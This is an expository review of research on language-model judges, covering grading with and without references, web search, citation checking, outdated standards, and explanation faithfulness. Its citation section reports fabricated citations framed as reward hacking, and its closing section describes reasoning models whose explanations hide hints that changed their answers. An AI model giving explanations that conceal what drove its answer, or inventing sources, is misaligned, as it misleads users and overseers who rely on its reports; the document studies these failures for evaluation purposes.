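Judges did badly on RGDT-Bench even though they had the rules and a detailed rubric, but that study differs from the one on denied requests in more than the question judges were asked. The denied requests involve at most ten facts, each with a few possible values, whereas the benchmark includes passages from real contracts and rule manuals. Judges using its rubric must also give a single probability that five requirements all hold, including for grounds that make no difference to the decision. Nobody has asked judges an outcome question about the benchmark's cases, so it is unclear how much a better question would help there.

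### Limits of recourse as a measure

Recourse validity shows that some change to the cited facts would work, but not that the explanation tells the person which change to make. Arunkumar V tested this by extracting the changes that explanations proposed and running the rules with exactly those changes. When three small models were prompted to tell the person what would need to change, 25% to 34% of their explanations were recourse-valid, but following the advice worked in only 17% to 21% of cases. The advice worked 59% to 64% of the time when the explanation was recourse-valid and at most 2% of the time when it wasn't. Under this prompt, the measure identified useless explanations well but overstated how often the others' advice would work.

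An explanation can also pass by listing every fact in the application as a reason. The list is bound to include a fact from each real reason, but it leaves the person no better informed. Arunkumar V therefore also reports precision, the share of cited facts that belong to a real reason. Precision fell for 10 of the 11 small models when they had to name every rule.

The measurements rely on a language model, Qwen3-14B, to identify which facts an explanation cites. One person checked 200 explanations and agreed with the model's verdict on recourse for 95% of them. In eight of the nine disagreements, the model's verdict was too favorable. Using a second model's labels changed the results very little, but one human annotator is weak support for a measure used on more than 140,000 explanations. Nobody manually checked the step that extracts the proposed changes.

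Of the recourse-valid explanations, 23% were incomplete. Under the food assistance rules, for example, one reason for denial combines two facts: the applicant is enrolled in higher education at least half-time and meets none of the exemptions for students. An explanation that cites only the enrolment still gives the applicant a way to qualify, by dropping below half-time. But it omits the exemptions, and meeting one might suit the applicant better.

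Even a complete explanation may offer the applicant no recourse. For example, certain convictions permanently bar a person from public housing. When Arunkumar V treated such facts as fixed, between 45% and 86% of the possible denials with several reasons had no remedy under the three sets of benefit rules. An honest explanation would make this clear, but the study did not measure whether the models' explanations did.

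### Three examiners and one omitted section

Whether an explanation counts as complete depends on whether it must only justify the decision or also cover everything the benchmark requires. The contract response judged all three conditions correctly and justified the decision, but it still counted as incomplete under the benchmark's standard. Neither standard is wrong, since an auditor may want to see how every condition enters into the decision, whereas someone who only wants to know why the answer is no may be satisfied with the decisive condition.

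Experts can disagree even when they share a written standard. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners graded 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. Each examiner had the question, a model answer and the official grading regulation. One answer reached the right conclusions about a company's liability and discussed whether the other party had acted in good faith. But it did not name Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the good-faith exception that is decisive in the model answer. The examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 out of 10.

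All three examiners agreed that the conclusions were right but disagreed about how the omission affected the reasoning. The regulation allows 0 to 1 points for a right answer with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but it does not specify how to score an answer that leaves out a decisive section. The strict examiner treated the omission as fatal, while the other two gave credit for the discussion of good faith.

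Three judge models given the same material scored the answer 5.5, 5.5 and 6. Each model's justification mentioned the missing section, so none of them had overlooked it. They lacked a rule for how much the omission should lower the score. The regulation contains no such rule, so a stronger judge could not find one there either.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues extended the test to 26 judge models. On the three answers with this kind of omission, 22 of the judges gave an average score of at least 5, close to the two lenient examiners' scores. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict examiner's scores, and it did so inconsistently. The three answers all come from one question, and three examiners are too few to show how common the strict view is in the profession. But the result shows a risk in choosing a judge by its agreement with the average expert. That method would favour the lenient reading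 here, and the developer might never learn that a qualified examiner had rejected it.

Agreement between judge models can hide the same problem. On the three disputed answers, where the regulation does not settle the question, the models mostly gave similar scores and the examiners did not. Over all 15 answers, agreement (Krippendorff's α) was 0.77 among the first three judge models and 0.36 among the examiners. Without the disputed answers, the figures are 0.79 and 0.73, so the larger gap over all 15 does not show that the models are more reliable graders.

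A developer can remove some of this uncertainty by stating in the rubric how much to penalize an omission. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) gives some reason to expect this to help, at least with strong judges. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 behaved very differently when the prompt left the criterion ambiguous, and more alike with a structured prompt. The structured prompt was not enough for the smaller models, and one of them, Llama-3-8B, missed more errors with it.

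## Whether the facts are true when the judge has no reference

An explanation can give every reason the rules require and still be false. Without a reference, a judge model can check the explanation's claims only against what it learned in training. That may be enough to check the warfarin reply's claim about ibuprofen, but the training text is unlikely to list which painkillers a particular clinic has in stock.

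Suppose a judge answers each question itself and accepts another model's answer only if the two match. It will miss exactly the errors it makes itself, and it will reject correct answers whenever its own is wrong. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, it will approve all of its own work. Real judges are less mechanical, but many of their mistakes fit this pattern.

### Answering a question and grading it

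Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how far a judge's grading depends on whether the judge can answer the question. Of their 200 questions, 160 came from BFF-Bench, a set of business and finance problems they wrote with experts for the study, and 40 were maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered every question, and three analysts marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting it as incorrect if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear majority for "correct" or "incorrect".

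Five of the six models also served as judges. They graded with no reference, with their own answer to the question as a reference, or with an answer written or corrected by a person. The researchers measured agreement with the analysts using Cohen's κ:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the analysts agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 80% of verdicts and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.6.

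The table shows κ for the two strongest judges when they chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Reference | GPT-4o, had it right | GPT-4o, had it wrong | Llama 3.3 70B, had it right | Llama 3.3 70B, had it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Judge's own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
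| Human answer | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Both kinds of failure appear here. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, it did not make full use of what it knew, since giving it its own answer raised κ from 0.51 to 0.78. On questions it had got wrong, its own answer did not help and may have hurt, although the drop from 0.28 to 0.14 is within the margin of error. Such questions are presumably harder to grade for other reasons too, but missing knowledge seems to have been the main problem, since the correct human reference raised κ to 0.80.

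Better references can matter more than a stronger judge model. When grading single answers with human references, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, reached a κ of 0.63, while GPT-4o using its own answers as references reached 0.52. When choosing between two answers, GPT-4o with its own answers did better (0.64 against 0.56). The analysts also saw the human references when they marked the answers, so some of the agreement may come from people and judges following the same text, including any mistakes in it.

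The reference has to be correct, but it doesn't have to be written by a person. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, κ was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had checked them, which is not a significant difference. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that had been deliberately made wrong. Wrong references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, were incorrect or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

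The judges also accepted more wrong answers when grading their own work than when grading other models' work. The gap was particularly large when they had no reference or used their own answer as the reference, and human references narrowed it. A judge that tends to repeat the mistakes it is supposed to catch would produce this pattern.

### Too generous or too harsh

Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and also found that they tended to credit incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the judges' verdicts, though usually fewer. On the subset that people had annotated, the changes generally agreed with human judgments.

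Judges can also flag many correct answers as false. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on HaluEval QA, a benchmark that pairs each correct answer with a false one. When the judge had the question and an answer but no supporting material, it flagged 54% of the correct answers as false. When it had only the answer, it flagged 20% of them and its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

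Their explanation is that seeing the question led the judge to produce its own answer and reject whatever differed from it. That answer was probably often wrong. In a separate test on the same benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 44.6% of questions correctly without the supporting material and 94.8% with it. The explanation is uncertain because the prompts with and without the question also differed in wording.

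The form of the answer may partly explain why some judges were generous and others harsh. Krumdick and colleagues graded worked solutions, and judges accept a conclusion more readily when it comes with a plausible argument. An answer that is only a name has no such argument. Instructions probably matter too, since Kumar and colleagues gave their judge a list of error types to look for. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge without a reference will be too generous, and correcting for generosity could make some judges worse.

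A judge's false accusations can make answers worse when a system revises them in response. In another experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a small Llama model revised its answers to HaluEval questions after reading comments from a judge that lacked the supporting material, and the answers got worse. The same happened on an instruction-following test, where the judge saw neither the instructions nor a list of possible requirements. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas simply telling the model to revise raised it to 87%.

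### When a reference helps and when it misleads

Kumar and colleagues also compared two things a developer might give a judge, a reference output and the source that the output was supposed to respect. They used the same judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on two tasks.

For HaluEval QA, the judge received either the question and answer alone or those plus the correct answer, a passage with the relevant knowledge, or both. For news summaries, it received either the summary alone or the summary plus the original article, a human-written summary of that article, or both. The judge had to flag the sentences that contained factual errors. The table gives balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

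| What the judge saw besides the output | Questions with one answer | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge or reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| The relevant knowledge or article | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| A reference answer or summary | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.618 |

On the questions, giving the judge the correct answer helped even more than giving it the knowledge behind that answer. Part of this advantage arises because a correct answer repeats the reference, so the judge only has to notice the match. With the reference, it wrongly flagged just 4.4% of correct answers. The share of false answers caught is a fairer comparison. The judge caught 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the knowledge.

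On the summaries, giving the judge only the reference did not help, and adding the reference to the article made the judge less accurate. The judge wrongly flagged 80% of correct sentences when given only the summary, 31% when also given the article, and 70% when given both the article and the reference. Two good summaries of the same article can include different facts. If a summary mentions the date of a trial and the reference does not, a judge that relies on the reference will flag the date as unsupported, even though it is in the article.

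It is less clear why the judge relied on the reference when it also had the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that comparing a sentence with a short summary is easier than finding the right passage in a long article. Their finding about summaries comes from one set of texts and one judge, but they predicted it in writing before the runs, and it held up in two repeats. The comparison on questions was exploratory, but it gave nearly the same figures three times. Most of their other numerical predictions failed. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the thresholds they had set.

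References can also be incomplete for questions with several correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges given only a reference give low scores to correct answers missing from the reference. Averaging several judges doesn't help, because they all make the same mistake.

Most explanations are more like summaries than one-word answers, because many different explanations of the same answer can be true. A reference answer of "no" would let a judge check the conclusion of the warfarin reply, but not its account of how the two drugs interact. If the reference is a full explanation, the judge might mark down a true statement that the reference leaves out. Where possible, a developer would do better to give the judge the final answer to check the conclusion against and the source material to check the explanation against.

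### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference provided. Each question had two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A judge that followed instructions would accept whichever answer matched the reference it was given.

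Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as a person who had never played football in reply to a question about goalkeepers. Others were wrong but plausible. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four judges lost on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges did especially badly.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
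| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen-3 30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy with random replacements was 49.8%, and a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%. The judges' most common failure was to reject an answer that matched the replacement reference. Replacements with famous names caused more errors than replacements with obscure ones. Step-by-step reasoning, examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

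Lee and colleagues' own results make it hard to accept their claim that this is a fundamental limitation of judge models. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3 lost far less than the ordinary one. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones, so training a model to reason may matter more here than its size.

The test also provides little evidence about how judges treat correct references. In one version, the researchers took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and replaced the true reference with the judge's own wrong answer. The judges graded about equally well with either reference. The researchers take this to show that judges follow a reference that agrees with their beliefs. But the true reference contradicted the judge's answer on these questions, and that apparently did little to hurt the grading. *No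 Free Labels* supports this, since it found that human references helped GPT-4o most on the questions it had got wrong.

A judge that rejects an absurd reference is factually correct, though it has not followed its instructions. Krumdick and colleagues saw a few cases in which a judge identified a reference as wrong and still graded the answer correctly. Overriding the reference is riskier when a fact has changed since the judge was trained, because the judge may reject an up-to-date reference as a mistake. Its verdict will look the same as when it rejects a reference that is actually wrong.

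### Letting the judge search

A judge without a reference can search for evidence. In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) built a judge that turns the question into a web query and reads up to three search results. It summarises them, notes whether they support the answer and what is still missing, and writes a better query. After a fixed number of rounds, it gives a verdict based on all the evidence. The first query uses only the question, so that a wrong answer doesn't steer the search at the start.

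In one case, a model named Erica Campbell as the singer of a television theme song. Judges without search marked this correct, while the judge with search found that the singer was Melonie Daniels. Where the researchers had human labels, search greatly improved agreement with them. When GPT-4o-mini graded its own answers, κ rose from 0.38 to 0.70 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and from 0.38 to 0.91 on AmbigQA, whose questions can be read in more than one way.

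The benefit of search depends on what the judge already knows. On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, search raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with a grader that had the reference answers from 59% to 78%. On TriviaQA, agreement was 86% with or without search. Newer models would know more of these answers, but their training still wouldn't cover later facts, such as where this year's conference is being held.

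Search can also fail. Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the searching judge disagreed with the human majority. In 23, the judge had misunderstood the question and searched for the wrong thing, and in 15 it had not found enough evidence.

Kumar and colleagues measured what happens when a judge receives the wrong document. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find errors in answers based on retrieved passages.

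| What the judge saw | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| The answer with a source for a different question | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The answer with the true source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

When given the wrong source, the judge objected to more of everything. Its detection seems to improve only because some of those objections happened to fall on real errors. Irrelevant text did much less harm when the true source was also present. Placing the source among up to ten other documents lowered the share of errors that Kumar and colleagues' judge found by 2 to 5 percentage points.

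The judge did not need much of the source either. With only the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as with the whole source, though false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. False alarms fell to 2.88 when the judge had the full source with numbered sentences and had to cite one for every objection. A judge with a search tool would therefore probably benefit more from finding the right passage than from collecting many pages. A page on the right topic with wrong facts could be worse than an irrelevant one, but neither study measured that.

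### Checking claims against data

A judge with the relevant data may be able to grade an explanation that it could not have written. In *TSQueryBench*, Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 artificial series of numbers, each 100 to 500 steps long, and questions about them, such as where a spike occurs. The models wrote explanations, which a person checked against the numbers. The models also had to pick the correct explanation from three and grade explanations one at a time as correct, partly correct or incorrect. When judging, they had the raw numbers but no reference explanation.

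| Model | Wrote a correct explanation | Chose the correct one of three | Graded single ones correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |

This looks like an exception to the link between answering and grading. A plausible reason is that the judge has less to search. If an explanation places a jump in the series at step 140, the judge can check that step directly, while a model writing its own explanation has to search the whole series. The same advantage could apply to any claim that specifies where to look.

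But the first column isn't directly comparable with the other two, because guessing gives 33% in the choice and grading tasks, while a model can hardly write a correct explanation by luck. Sivalingam and colleagues' conclusion that models can grade such explanations reliably holds at most for the better models. When grading single explanations, Claude 3 Haiku scored close to the guessing rate and Llama 3.1 8B scored below it. The incorrect explanations came from fixed rules that changed a number, shifted a position or reversed a trend, and a model's natural mistakes may be harder to spot. All six models are well behind the current leaders.

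### What stronger judges change

A stronger judge knows or can work out the answers to more questions. GPT-4o answered 68% of the BFF-Bench questions correctly, and the best models of 2026 would probably do much better, so they should also be better at grading that set, even without references. GPT-5's results suggest that strong models have also become much better at following a reference they disagree with.

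The models being judged are improving too. When a developer uses last year's best model to grade a new one, the judge is weakest on the hardest questions, which are the most likely to show whether the new model is better. Using the new model to grade itself does not solve this, because it may repeat its own mistakes. None of these studies has compared how accurately the strongest 2026 judges grade questions they can answer with how accurately they grade questions they can't, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

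A more capable judge did little better when the information it lacked was in a document. Kumar and colleagues also saw this when they compared cheap and expensive judges on answers based on retrieved passages. The worst judge with the passages beat the best one without them (F1 of 0.336 against 0.217). This is weaker evidence about general knowledge, because a judge could not have learned in training whether an answer agrees with a particular passage. A stronger judge should have a real advantage on well-documented facts.

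Without a reference, a judge model can't reliably check facts that its training could not have included, such as a patient's current prescriptions or a rule that changed last week. Adding more judges is unlikely to help, since Rao, Callison-Burch and others found that judges tend to make the same mistakes. For such claims, the developer has to give the judge the record or a way to look it up, or let it answer that it cannot tell.

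## Whether cited sources exist and support the claim

A citation can be wrong in four ways, and a judge needs different information to detect each. The source may not exist, it may not say what the explanation claims, what it says may be false, or a later version may have replaced it.

Suppose an assistant tells a clinic that every patient on warfarin needs a blood test every four weeks, and cites page 12 of the 2015 Northfield guideline. The guideline and the findings below are invented for this example.

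| Check | What the judge must be given | Finding for the guideline | What a judge can do with the explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | A bibliographic lookup | A library catalogue lists it | Try to recall the title, or ask whether it looks plausible |
| It says what is claimed | The passage | Page 12 gives the four-week rule only for patients with unstable results | Guess what such a guideline would say |
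| What it says is true | Independent evidence | Trials support testing those patients at least that often | Compare the claim with what it learned in training |
| It is still current | The dates of later versions | A 2021 edition replaced it and shortened the interval to two weeks | Try to recall a later edition |

A judge that only looked the guideline up would approve this citation, although it misstates the rule and the rule is out of date.

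### Looking for the source

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) estimates that 34% of answers from open models trained to follow instructions contained at least one citation that was fabricated or did not support its claim. The figure rose to 74% when the prompt asked for citations. A third of the questions had no correct citation to give, so rates in ordinary use should be lower.

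A judge model that cannot look up sources has to rely on its memory of the literature. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests this with real references and references containing one of 14 kinds of error, such as an invented title or the wrong conference.

| Judge | Faulty references flagged | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
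| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Checking program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 with lookups | 99.0% | 3.7% |

Nearly all the real references were to papers from major machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, which the models may well have seen in training. GPT-5.1 without lookups flagged 75.9% of the real references to papers from 2024 and 2025.

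When most references are real, even a modest rate of false alarms can make most flags wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 references (2%) are faulty. At the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would flag about 18 of the faulty references and 158 real ones, so nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

Giving GPT-5.1 up to five database lookups raised both its detection rate and its false alarms, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though no database is complete. Kim and colleagues got much better results by running a checking program first and passing only the unresolved references to a model. But they developed the program alongside the benchmark and treat its results as an upper bound.

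Looking up a citation in a database doesn't show whether the source supports the claim. Naboulsi found that database checks alone matched a person's labels on only 46% of a sample, partly for this reason and partly because the databases lacked some real works. Naboulsi therefore added a judge model that searched the web for every citation the databases had not confirmed.

The ranking of these systems depends on what counts as an error. *HALLMARK* counts a real paper cited with the wrong conference as faulty, whereas Naboulsi treats a wrong year or venue as a minor mistake in a real citation. *CiteAudit* (2026), another benchmark, excuses small formatting errors if a reader can still identify the work. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on four kinds of real but inaccurate references as false positives, their checking program alone moved ahead of the program and model combined. A likely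 reason is that the program had flagged only 44.7% of the wrong venues, and under this narrower definition of an error it was right to pass the rest.

### References that impress without a check

Judges may also favour an answer just because it has references. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested for this authority bias by having a model invent a plausible book source with a random author, year and page number. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) cites work in which judges took even irrelevant references as a sign of quality, but its own attempts to sway GPT-4o-mini by adding references failed. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that appeals to authority swayed reasoning models more on factual questions than on questions of preference.

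More recent judges are still susceptible. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on 500 pairs of answers. In each pair, the wrong answer contained invented citations and scholarly jargon, while the right answer was plain. In a separate test, the wrong answer was worded confidently and the right one hesitantly.

| Judge | Chose the wrong answer with invented citations | Same, after a warning | Chose the wrong answer with confident wording |
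|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.2% | 9.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.8% | 17.2% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.0% | 25.2% | 7.2% |

The study did not report how often the judges chose the wrong answer when neither answer was altered. But both tests took their questions from the same collection, and the judges made far fewer errors in the second, so the invented citations and jargon probably caused most of the errors in the first.

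Warning the judge about this particular bias before it read the answers corrected 62 of Claude Opus 4.6's 106 mistakes. Asking it to review its verdict afterwards corrected only 28. In the typical failure, the model identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict unbiased.

References influence a judge most when little else separates two answers. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) showed judges the same answer with and without displayed sources and allowed them to call a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the version with sources 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Source labels had a stronger effect than added length or quoted evidence. But when the answer with sources was clearly wrong, the judges chose correctly at least 93% of the time.

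Instructions to ignore citations removed this preference, but the stricter ones also led judges to call ties even when the plain answer had more complete reasoning. Two human annotators had confirmed this difference in reasoning for most of those pairs.

Judges react to some details of a reference list. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) altered the references in one of two competing answers and showed the pairs to four open models that had no access to the sources. Wrong years and scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose the altered answer. Swapping the links so that each led to a different paper made them only 2 to 4 points less likely to choose it. The judges also showed no clear dislike of answers whose citations did not match their own reference list, although people did and the mismatch can be seen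 in the text without a lookup.

### Comparing the claim with the passage

Checking only whether a cited source exists misses most bad citations in some fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations of legal rules by 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real rule that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a rule that did not exist. The study's judge model, asked to flag wrong or invented citations, agreed with a team of three lawyers on 91% of the answers that cited a rule.

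A judge model can check whether the four-week rule covers every patient only if it is given page 12 of the Northfield guideline or recalls it. Even then, it still has to notice that the phrase "every patient" appears in the claim but not on the page.

Judges often fail to notice when a claim slightly overstates its source. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with 198 passages, each paired with one claim that the passage justified and one that went slightly further. For example, a passage put the reproduction number of Ebola at around 1.5 to 2.0, and the stronger claim gave it as 2.0. Four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each claim against its passage. When asked an ordinary question about support, they failed to score the justified claim higher in 47.2% of cases.

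A tie counted as a failure, and the judges had only three levels of support, so many failures may be cases where both claims received full marks, which still means the judge missed the overclaim. Asking the judges whether the claim was stronger than the passage allowed cut the failure rate to 24.5%, while a prompt with irrelevant criteria left it at 50.9%. The researchers chose passages with limits that are easy to overstep, so these rates don't apply to ordinary citations.

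Judges can also be too strict. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, includes claims taken directly from papers and supported by them. In a sample of 150 such claims that a judge had rejected, 91.3% of the errors arose because the judge demanded too much or the search missed the right passage. A stricter prompt would help with overclaims but make judges more likely to demand too much.

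The labels are not always clear either. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers altered citations in US court documents so that the cited page should no longer support the text. In 84% to 88% of cases, human annotators agreed that it did not, so some errors that judge models appear to miss may not be errors. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a panel of judge models can't settle such disagreements, because a majority vote over different standards is still not based on correct labels.

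### When the source itself is wrong

A claim can match its source and still be false. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests whether quotes from clinical guidelines support a model's claims, tells its judge to use only the quote as evidence and ignore outside knowledge. This is a sensible way to measure support, but a judge that follows the instruction has to approve a claim that accurately repeats a guideline's mistake.

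Without independent evidence, such as trials of different testing intervals, the judge can check the source only against its own knowledge, and it may still defer to the source. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) describes work by Molfetta and colleagues in which models trusted false legal sources too readily when the sources looked authoritative. Larger models seemed more prone to this.

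### Whether the source is still current

The cited passage usually can't show that a later document has replaced its source. The main experiment by Shah and colleagues tests whether judges notice this in 48 cases where one internet standard replaced another. In one case, RFC 6342 replaced RFC 6312, a document on mobile networks, a month after RFC 6312 came out, and both had the same title. The judge received a question about which document specifies a topic on a given date, an answer citing one document, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both the older and the newer document. The researchers removed sentences stating the replacement from the abstracts, so the judge usually had to infer it.

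They paired each outdated citation with three correct ones, to expose judges that catch outdated citations by objecting to anything old.

| The answer cites | Correct? | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The old standard, after its replacement | No | The judge missed the replacement |
| The new standard, on the same date | Yes | The judge objects to current documents |
| The old standard, before its replacement existed | Yes | The judge ignores the date in the question |
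| A different standard that a newer one updated but did not replace | Yes | The judge objects whenever a similar newer document exists |

The date control was useful in a pilot because it showed that Qwen 2.5 32B flagged current citations about as often as outdated ones. The model flagged 42 of the 48 outdated citations and 43 of the 48 answers that cited the same standards when they were current.

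Judges also had to give a reason for each objection. To avoid crediting irrelevant complaints, an objection counted as a catch only if the reason was that a later document had replaced the cited one. In the pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to all 24 outdated citations when it saw only the citation, but gave the right reason for 11. In the main experiment, it objected to 22 of the 48 answers that correctly cited the new standard, but never on the grounds that the standard was out of date. Counting these objections would have made it seem much worse at recognizing a current standard than it was.

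Developers often give a judge a record of which documents have replaced which. With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, about as many as a simple program that looks up the answer in the record. Real records have gaps, so the researchers deleted half of the replacements, which left 24 outdated standards listed as in force. The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught when given the same two abstracts but different information from the record.

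| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", labelled as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The same thing happened when the researchers deleted a different random half, although the two halves shared 12 replacements, and when the record contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded.

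In nearly all the cases they missed, the judges raised no objection at all. They may have lacked a suitable way to report a conflict between the record and the abstracts, so the researchers added that conflict as a reason they could give. Gemini gave it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, but the other judges gave it for at most three.

It was reasonable for the judges to trust a record that gave no sign of being incomplete. When the record was labelled as unverified or came with a warning about its gaps, every judge except Gemma recovered most of its lost catches, though Claude's improvement was not statistically significant. False alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of the 48 updated standards with the plain "in force" line, but eight with the warning, the same number as with no record. With the warning, the judges seem to have gone back to relying on the abstracts instead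 of weighing them against the record.

The abstracts were an imperfect guide. With no record, the judges missed 2 to 17 of the 48 outdated citations and wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of the updated standards. Every updated standard they flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document. When an old standard and its replacement had different titles, Gemma caught 2 of 15 and GPT-5.5 caught 13. The judges probably relied on how similar the documents were, which may work less well for contracts, where an amendment can look nothing like the original agreement.

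The experiment covers only one field and only replacements of whole documents, but a developer can repeat it on other collections by deleting known replacements from the record. If the judge then catches no more outdated citations than a lookup does, completing the record will probably help more than switching to a different judge.

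## Whether the explanation reports what caused the answer

A judge that has the source can check a citation, but no document records what caused a model's answer. Researchers have to find that out by changing something and running the model again. The table shows how three such tests would apply to the assistant that advised against ibuprofen because of the doctor's remark.

| Test | What the researcher does | Evidence that the explanation is unfaithful |
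|---|---|---|
| Remove a cue | Deletes the doctor's remark and asks again | The answer changes, though the explanation never mentioned the remark |
| Damage the reasoning | Deletes or corrupts the steps about bleeding before the assistant answers | The answer stays the same |
| Predict the model | Shows a reader the explanation and asks what the assistant would tell a warfarin patient whose doctor had said nothing | The reader expects a no, and the assistant says yes |

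A judge model can help with parts of these tests, such as checking whether an explanation mentions a cue. But the decisive evidence comes from the extra runs, which are not available to a judge that reads only the explanation.

### Planting a cue

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the first test to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who planted cues in prompts. For example, they arranged the right answers in the worked examples to follow a positional pattern, or attributed one answer to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention the cues.

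In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried this on reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length would mislead a judge that treated it as a sign of openness.

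Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. The share of influential hints that a model acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also depended on the kind of hint. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A judge therefore can't assume that one model's acknowledgment rate holds for another model, or even for another kind of hint.

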